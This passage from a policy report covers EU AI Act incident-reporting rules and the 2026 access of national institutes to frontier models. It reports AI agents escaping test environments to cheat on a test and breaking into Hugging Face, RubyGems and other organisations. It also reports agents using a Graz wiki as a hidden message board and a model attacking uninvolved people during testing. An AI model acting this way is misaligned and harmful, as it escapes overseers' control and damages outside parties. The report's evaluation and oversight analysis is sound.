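- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition speaks of AI systems rather than models and does not mention hacking. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each kind of harm:

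| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

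A company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread and officials who hear of it quickly may still be able to limit the damage.

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A company could put off the deadline by not looking for incidents, so signatories also commit to checking sources such as police reports, social media and research papers, and to making it easy for customers and others to report problems.

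The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the company's response and anything the company thinks the authorities should do. The company can send its root cause analysis later, along with any patterns it has noticed, such as a series of near misses. It sends all this to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code does not require it to publish the report.

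Suppose the Californian company learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a hospital's network. The first report is due by 6 March. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 3 April at the latest. If it has repaired what it can and dealt with the underlying risk by 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. It must keep its records for at least five years.

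A company doesn't have to file a separate report on a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But a near miss can oblige the company to update the Model Report of a similar model, which could partly close the gap for unreleased models. For example, if an internal model almost escapes, the company may have to reconsider why it thinks a similar model on the market is safe.

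Companies may hesitate to report a failure to the authority that can fine them. The Code therefore states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

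A company that hasn't signed the safety chapter, such as Meta, has no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but the guidance covers high-risk systems and leaves out the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a secure test environment, reached the internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the test, and one of them was OpenAI's flagship model, Sol. She called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

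Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations.

Two more cases involving OpenAI became public in September. On the 5th, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On the 11th, researchers published an account of how OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages to programmers, in May. That attack happened before the one on Hugging Face but became public after it.

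*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Graz wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The article's account of the Commission's dealings with the two companies mentions no formal incident report on Hugging Face or on the organisations that Anthropic's model entered.

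On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which became public on 14 October. Euronews, which broke the story, said the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. On 9 October, Commissioner Virkkunen had told the scientific panel that the Office was asking providers of the most advanced models about their security, including whether they run models in environments the models can't escape.

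In November the Commission asked both companies further questions, which Uuk summarises from a report by the news service Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

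The Commission is preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

### Did the companies have to report?

An incident is reportable only if the Act covers the model and the harm is serious enough. If the harm is serious, the three readings lead to these results:

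| Status of the model | Release reading | Lifecycle reading | Internal-use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Unreleased, but meant for the EU market | Not reportable | Reportable | Only if its internal use is essential for a product or affects people's rights |
| Meant to stay in-house | Not reportable | Not reportable | Only if its internal use is essential for a product or affects people's rights |

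The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack on a company's working systems, so it fits the Code's five-day category well. It fits the Act's own definition less clearly, because it would have to have caused serious harm to property, for instance, or exposed personal data in breach of EU law. It would be awkward for OpenAI to rely on the Act's narrower list after signing the Code, but that defence could still succeed because the Code cannot create new legal duties.

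Whether the Act covered the models depends largely on when OpenAI released them. If Sol was already on the EU market, the incident was reportable even under the release reading, because the exclusion for testing ends when a model is released. This would be true even if OpenAI was testing a new version, since the Commission treats everything a provider builds on the same pre-training run as one model. If the other model was unreleased, only the lifecycle reading would clearly cover it. The Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

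The timing also gives OpenAI a possible objection to a fine. Its role in the incident was public by 28 July at the latest, so the five-day reporting deadline passed by 2 August, the day the Commission's enforcement powers began. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but OpenAI could argue that nobody could yet enforce it when the deadline passed. That objection would be weaker if the company still had not reported the incident weeks later.

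The same questions about release and seriousness apply to Anthropic's case. Unauthorised access to three organisations looks like a serious breach, and Anthropic has also signed the Code. If its model was still unreleased, Anthropic would not have to report the breach under the release reading. It probably would not have to under the internal-use reading either, unless the break-ins affected people's rights in the EU. Relying on that effect would be strange, because the duty to prevent such harm would then begin only after the harm had happened.

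The Graz episode is harder to classify. Agents that leave messages on someone else's wiki do little obvious damage, and on the published facts this looks more like a warning sign than a serious incident. OpenAI may have reported it out of caution, and the report doesn't show that the company accepts a broad reading of the law.

The RubyGems attack shows the weakness of a reporting deadline that starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI knew about its agents' role in May and the Act covered the model, a report was due within days. If the company learned of it only from the researchers, it may have met the deadline, but its monitoring had missed an attack by its own agents for about four months.

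Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission might not need to prove a failure to report. This would avoid the argument about which harms are serious, since a provider must assess the risk of losing control of a model whether or not anyone gets hurt. The exclusion for research would still be an obstacle, and it is the reason lawyers doubt that the Act covers the tests at all. The Commission's strongest case would concern a model already on the market, where an escape suggests that the provider underestimated a risk it was legally required to assess.

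### Is the EU's response too weak?

Several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, want the Commission to go further. Van Lanschot and Sieper joined November's open letter calling for full enforcement. According to the letter, AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents in 2026.

Virkkunen defends the existing rules. She said in October that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission would make sure companies follow the Act. She has also warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. She is seeking wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

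The critics are right that the Commission has moved slowly compared with what it expects of companies. A signatory has five days to report a serious cyberattack, but the formal questions about the incidents became public eleven weeks after Hugging Face was attacked. The Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been in November. It would have known the number if providers had sent full reports on time.

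However, the Commission has a good reason to establish the facts before it opens a case. If it acted against a model that turned out to be outside the Act, a court could rule that the Act covers only released models, which could leave the Commission unable to regulate internal models for years. Its questions about effects in the EU may help it show that the Act applies.

The threat of a recall also does little about internal models. It gives the Commission leverage over a company's products, but the Commission can't recall a model that was never on the market. The Commission could do more by revising its guidelines to explain when internal use is "essential". For instance, they might count internal use as essential when a company relies on a model with systemic risk to build or monitor its public models. The revised guidelines would not bind a court, but companies would know what the Commission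 intends to enforce.

Only legislators can remove the doubt completely, and they could do so without applying the whole Act to research. They could require companies to contain their most capable models and report serious incidents from the start of training, but delay the documentation and copyright duties until release. A laboratory whose experiments stayed inside its own systems would then have little extra to do.

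## How national institutes test models, and who was given access in 2026

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers unreleased models, but British and American officials test such models by agreement with the companies that develop them. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at hacking. An EU agency first got to test a model from the same family about five months later. By late September, British officials had lost some of their early access.

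### A testing body without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took its present name in 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and can pay above the usual government rates. According to its website, AISI is a directorate of the science ministry, so it is a research body inside the government and not a regulator.

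Its agreements with companies are not enforceable either. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* states that it is "voluntary, not legally binding". A similar memorandum with Google DeepMind includes a promise of closer work with the institute. The government could not use either agreement to make the company keep sharing its models.

Companies have their own reasons to take part, since they may learn of a weakness before criminals find it. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their systems more secure. The institute's researchers look for ways around a model's safeguards and work with the developer to strengthen them.

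By April 2026 the institute had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch, according to The Decoder. Testing is most useful before release, because the developer can still change or delay the model, but on these figures pre-release testing was not yet routine.

### One test from access to publication

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute published its results the following Monday. The institute had probably started testing before the announcement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

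In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute's challenges have four levels of difficulty. At the two harder levels, it averaged the results of five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A real attack requires many such steps in the right order, on several machines. The institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulating a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from the first look at a company's network to complete control of it. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The two best models each had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and did as follows:

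| | Complete attacks | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts in which it completed the attack on the network. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of those. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed.

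Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. Even 11% would be worrying if an attacker could keep trying, because ten independent attempts at that rate give a 69% chance of at least one success. But in a real company, a failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next one harder.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when told to and given network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test range had no defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who let it use more tokens might get better results.

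Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment, so the test showed little about whether the model could sabotage machinery. The institute did not present the failure as reassuring.

British ministers received the findings quickly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute had tested the model and already acted on the results. The public got the main figures and some advice, such as installing security updates promptly and keeping good logs. The institute's post does not mention any changes Anthropic made in response, so outsiders can't judge how much the feedback affected the model.

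A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement alone. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least three successes nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

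The institute also uses its tests to measure how fast AI models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that their hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

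The institute's findings can influence policy but aren't binding. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

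### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under the previous administration, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The five companies include most of the leading American developers, but not Meta.

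The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The centre's purpose is national security more than consumer protection. NIST says the agreements also help the government understand the state of international AI competition. That gives the centre a reason to see American models before foreign governments do, even friendly ones. The centre can't force a company to cooperate, but other parts of the US government have stronger powers and used them in June.

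### National and EU testers in Europe

France set up its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 by bringing together four organisations: the testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The defence and national security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly lead INESIA. LNE (2025) lists three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over some 15 years, in areas including translation and robotics. This has given it valuable experience in measurement, though much of that work predates models that can break into a network.

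Other member states divide the work differently. Spain's AESIA oversees how organisations use AI. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, took up the Mythos question because it concerns hacking, but BSI's main job is to protect computer systems. A company that wants to share a sensitive model with the EU therefore has no obvious single partner comparable to UK AISI.

The EU has two testers outside the AI Office. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mainly helps governments and companies defend against cyberattacks. The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's science service. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that both have begun testing Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

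The Joint Research Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. The tests are part of a wider study of models' abilities, weaknesses and risks, which also covers American and European models. One official said that safety and security are not the study's main focus, so it is not a substitute for the risk tests in the Code of Practice. ENISA is testing a couple of Chinese models and also has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

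Testers have full access to models with open weights. They can retrain the model, remove its refusals and repeat an experiment as often as they like, without the company knowing. The results can also hint at what closed models can do. UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Because of this lag, European officials can't rely on open models to learn of a new ability when it first appears in a closed model.

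ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are also building a shared test platform and expect to finish it by the end of 2026. Organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health will be able to try AI tools on mock networks without endangering real ones. A hospital could, for example, test whether a model helps its staff repair flaws. The platform may also help ENISA meet developers' security conditions, because it is part of the Commission's plan for secure access to advanced models.

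The testers differ most in what they can do if a company says no:

| Tester | Power to obtain a model | Timing | Access | Publication | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | can order access and fine a refusal | whenever the legal conditions are met | up to weights, source code and employee-level access | no compulsory evaluation public by early December 2026 | orders to reduce risk, withdrawal, fines |
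| UK AISI | none | before or after release | whatever the company agrees to | selected results | feedback to the company, advice to ministers |
| CAISI | none | before or after release | often with reduced or no safeguards | limited when tests are classified | voluntary changes, advice across government |
| ENISA | none over model providers | after launch in the 2026 cases | Mythos 5 for defensive use only | apparently no results yet for Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra | advice on cyber defence |
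| Joint Research Centre | not needed for open models | after release | complete weights, on its own computers | apparently no results yet from the study | evidence for the Commission |

Only the AI Office can issue an order based on a bad test result. If UK AISI had decided in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for anyone to use, it could only have tried to persuade Anthropic or asked ministers to act.

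### From April to September

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. The core members were twelve American technology companies, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations it didn't name. UK AISI tested the model, but no EU body is known to have had access. Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The Decoder reported that BSI learned something about how the model worked but couldn't test it.

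Pressure on Anthropic grew in May, when thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Anthropic had declined an invitation to the hearing, citing short notice.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor of the exchequer who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new OpenAI model that could find and exploit software flaws, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The offer became public on 11 May. Osborne said it would help defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure, but it also made OpenAI look more helpful than its main rival.

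Anthropic made its own offer of access to Mythos after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The agreement was in principle, and ENISA did not yet have access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a sufficiently secure way to use the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source as saying that the priority was now to agree on the terms.

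Soon after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed the discovery of a jailbreak that could get past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Mythos 5 returned for a small group of approved organisations on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

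UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, while ENISA was still waiting for access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that during the test the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, but Euronews described it as mostly recommendations that relied on negotiated access to American models (*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, 2026).

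OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after UK AISI had tested it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had access within about a week. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 as well. The confirmation came five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and more than three months after Anthropic's offer.

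The two waiting times are not quite comparable, because Astra was a public release while Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners. A fairer comparison is with UK AISI, which got to test Mythos 5 at least several weeks before ENISA did. A five-month delay is slightly longer than models' hacking abilities take to double, at the rate UK AISI estimated in February.

ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's version, so any results would be hard for outsiders to interpret.

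### The British lose their place

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that British officials feared a protectionist turn among US companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic did not explain its decision. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the British government's reply that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release and that it still worked closely with Anthropic.

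A similar problem arose on 22 September, three weeks after the first missed model, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report that Kelly (2026) summarises in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

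The policy seems to give the Americans first access rather than ban others from testing. If it already applied to Astra, the British were still able to test that model before its public release. But whoever tests second may have too little time to do so. If the American review ends the day before launch, the British have one day, and a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to postpone a release for a foreign institute with no power over it.

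Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that depends on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety. He said that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI, so leaving it out means losing some of the best testers. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex objects that UK AISI depends on voluntary participation, and wants independent testing to be compulsory.

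Newton-Rex is right about the weakness, but a British law would not remove it entirely. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, as the EU effectively can. But it could hardly force an American company to hand over a model it doesn't offer in Britain, especially if the US government objected.

### Why did the EU wait longer?

The simplest explanation for EU agencies' lack of access in the first weeks is that Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing, and in April no law obliged it to include one of them. OpenAI's offer of access in May suggests that an American company could choose to be more forthcoming. But OpenAI was responding partly to the row over Mythos and had a commercial reason to please the Commission, so its offer doesn't prove that Anthropic was unreasonable in April.

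Anthropic also needed a tester it could trust with the model. UK AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and already had the staff, the cyber ranges and a working relationship with the company. The Decoder argues that the EU's main problem was that it could not offer Anthropic a technically equal partner. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire because pay was rigid and procedures took months. This explanation fits well with the months the two sides spent on the terms of access that summer. Neither side has published those terms, so it is hard to judge how much of that time was necessary.

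The security conditions addressed real risks. Anyone who stole Mythos 5 from a poorly protected agency would have a powerful hacking tool without the public version's filters. UK AISI's accident in July shows that even an experienced tester can fail to keep such a model's actions inside the exercise. A cautious company could reasonably want to see ENISA's arrangements before granting access, though it would have had to ask UK AISI the same questions.

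US government pressure clearly explains part of ENISA's wait until September. Nobody could use Mythos 5 for most of June, and afterwards only approved organisations could. But UK AISI's test in July suggests that the restrictions did not exclude every foreign body, so they can't fully explain the delay. The evidence of pressure is strongest for the later British case, where an American official openly defended the policy. For Mythos 5.1, the only evidence is British officials' suspicion.

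Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, partly blames European regulation for Europe's exclusion from access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, she called the exclusion a "rational choice" and said Anthropic might avoid the Act's duties by keeping Mythos in a closed preview, off the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, similarly said the EU was on the sidelines because the model had not been released there.

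The argument is somewhat persuasive for April, because a company that expected documentation duties, risk assessments and possible fines had a reason not to offer Mythos Preview to European customers. It is less clear why those duties would stop the company from giving a public agency access for testing, which is hardly a commercial release. Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, and in June it released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, to the public in Europe and elsewhere. By then it had accepted the duties it was supposedly trying to avoid, but ENISA still waited three months for access.

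Britain's experience is the best evidence against regulation as the main cause of lost access. Britain has no law comparable to the AI Act, yet it lost early access to several models in September. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British rules on online speech, but American officials gave a simpler reason, which was that they wanted to go first. Ilves herself does not think weaker rules would be enough. She points out that delaying a fine would not give the EU the secure laboratory she wants it to have, along with a confidential route for testing sensitive models.

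Capacity and Anthropic's choice therefore seem to explain most of the wait in spring, while security talks and American restrictions seem to explain most of it in summer. The exact share of each cannot be known without the correspondence between Anthropic, the Commission and the US government.

### Did the AI Act open the door?

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand access to models. Article 55, to which The Next Web attributed ENISA's access, lists the duties of providers. No public source shows that the Commission used Article 92 to obtain either model. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" for the access to Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

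ENISA's terms of access also look like a voluntary arrangement. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the AI Office, not to ENISA. A regulator investigating systemic risk would probably not accept a restriction to defensive use, because it would need to test whether a model can attack a power grid, for example. ENISA got much the same kind of access as Anthropic's other partners, which numbered about 200 by September and included NATO.

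The threat of Article 92 may still have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. Regnier said in May that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed". ENISA got access 39 days after the powers began. But Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before they began, and the Commission has not said whether its new powers affected the talks.

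The Commission would have had a fairly good legal case for access to Mythos 5, because Fable 5 was already on the EU market and the two would probably count as one model under the Commission's guidelines. Its case for access to the original Mythos Preview would have been much weaker, because Anthropic had neither released it to the public nor, as far as anyone knows, supplied it to customers in the EU. A voluntary arrangement avoided that dispute, but it also left the Commission without a precedent to cite if another company refuses access.

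## Joint tests by the AI Office and national institutes

UK AISI, CAISI and ENISA each negotiated their own access to frontier models in 2026. The AI Office has taken part in joint tests with national institutes, using models the testers could already access. These tests were mainly meant to improve testing methods, partly by finding out why two competent teams can get different scores for the same model. The Commission will need to understand those differences if it ever bases an order or a fine on a test result.

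### The International Network

The institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office holds the EU's seat. France has its own seat, while Germany and Spain take part only through the EU.

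The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Office and the UK coordinated its joint statement on risk assessment. The European Commission said at the time that members hoped eventually to reach "complementary testing", which suggests that they would divide up the work rather than all run the same tests.

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus on measurement to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Members also want different things from the Network. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes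 part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", while the AI Office has to enforce the AI Act. Members can probably cooperate on measurement without agreeing about regulation.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a small pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes mainly wanted to practise testing together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

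| Institute | School mathematics (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams compared their code and records and traced the differences to the limit on answer length and how the software picked out the final answer. For example, if the limit cuts a model off before it writes "42", the software marks it wrong even though its reasoning was right.

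After the correction, the error rate Singapore recorded fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the original mistakes came from the test, not the model.

The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong. The American score shows what the model can do with careful prompting, and the others are closer to what a casual user might get. For models with systemic risk, the Code's rules on elicitation call for the American approach.

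Only the American institute ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, so the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Safety rules in ten languages

The second exercise, published on 10 February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and every other member except the United States took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

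*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people checked them.

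On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not show which model was which. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, within about 10 to 15 points. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

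The automated grader's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user.

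Translation caused problems that no grader could fix, because a literal translation can change what a question tests. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid under Canadian law.

### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

In July 2025 the Network published its third and largest exercise, which tested agents and involved the same nine members. Testers have to judge an agent's actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, as well as its final answer. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the one on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

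*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first strand gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The testers added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests involving a file or web page that contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but easy to get wrong, for instance because two possible recipients had the same name.

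The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open model averaged 23%. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different, so they are only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The pass rates are also a poor measure of danger, because an agent failed if it helped a criminal but also if it refused a harmless request or could not work out how to complete it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

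A lack of skill can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the data-leak tasks, the smaller agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team found that it was often just worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. The French team recommends separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would make such effects easier to see.

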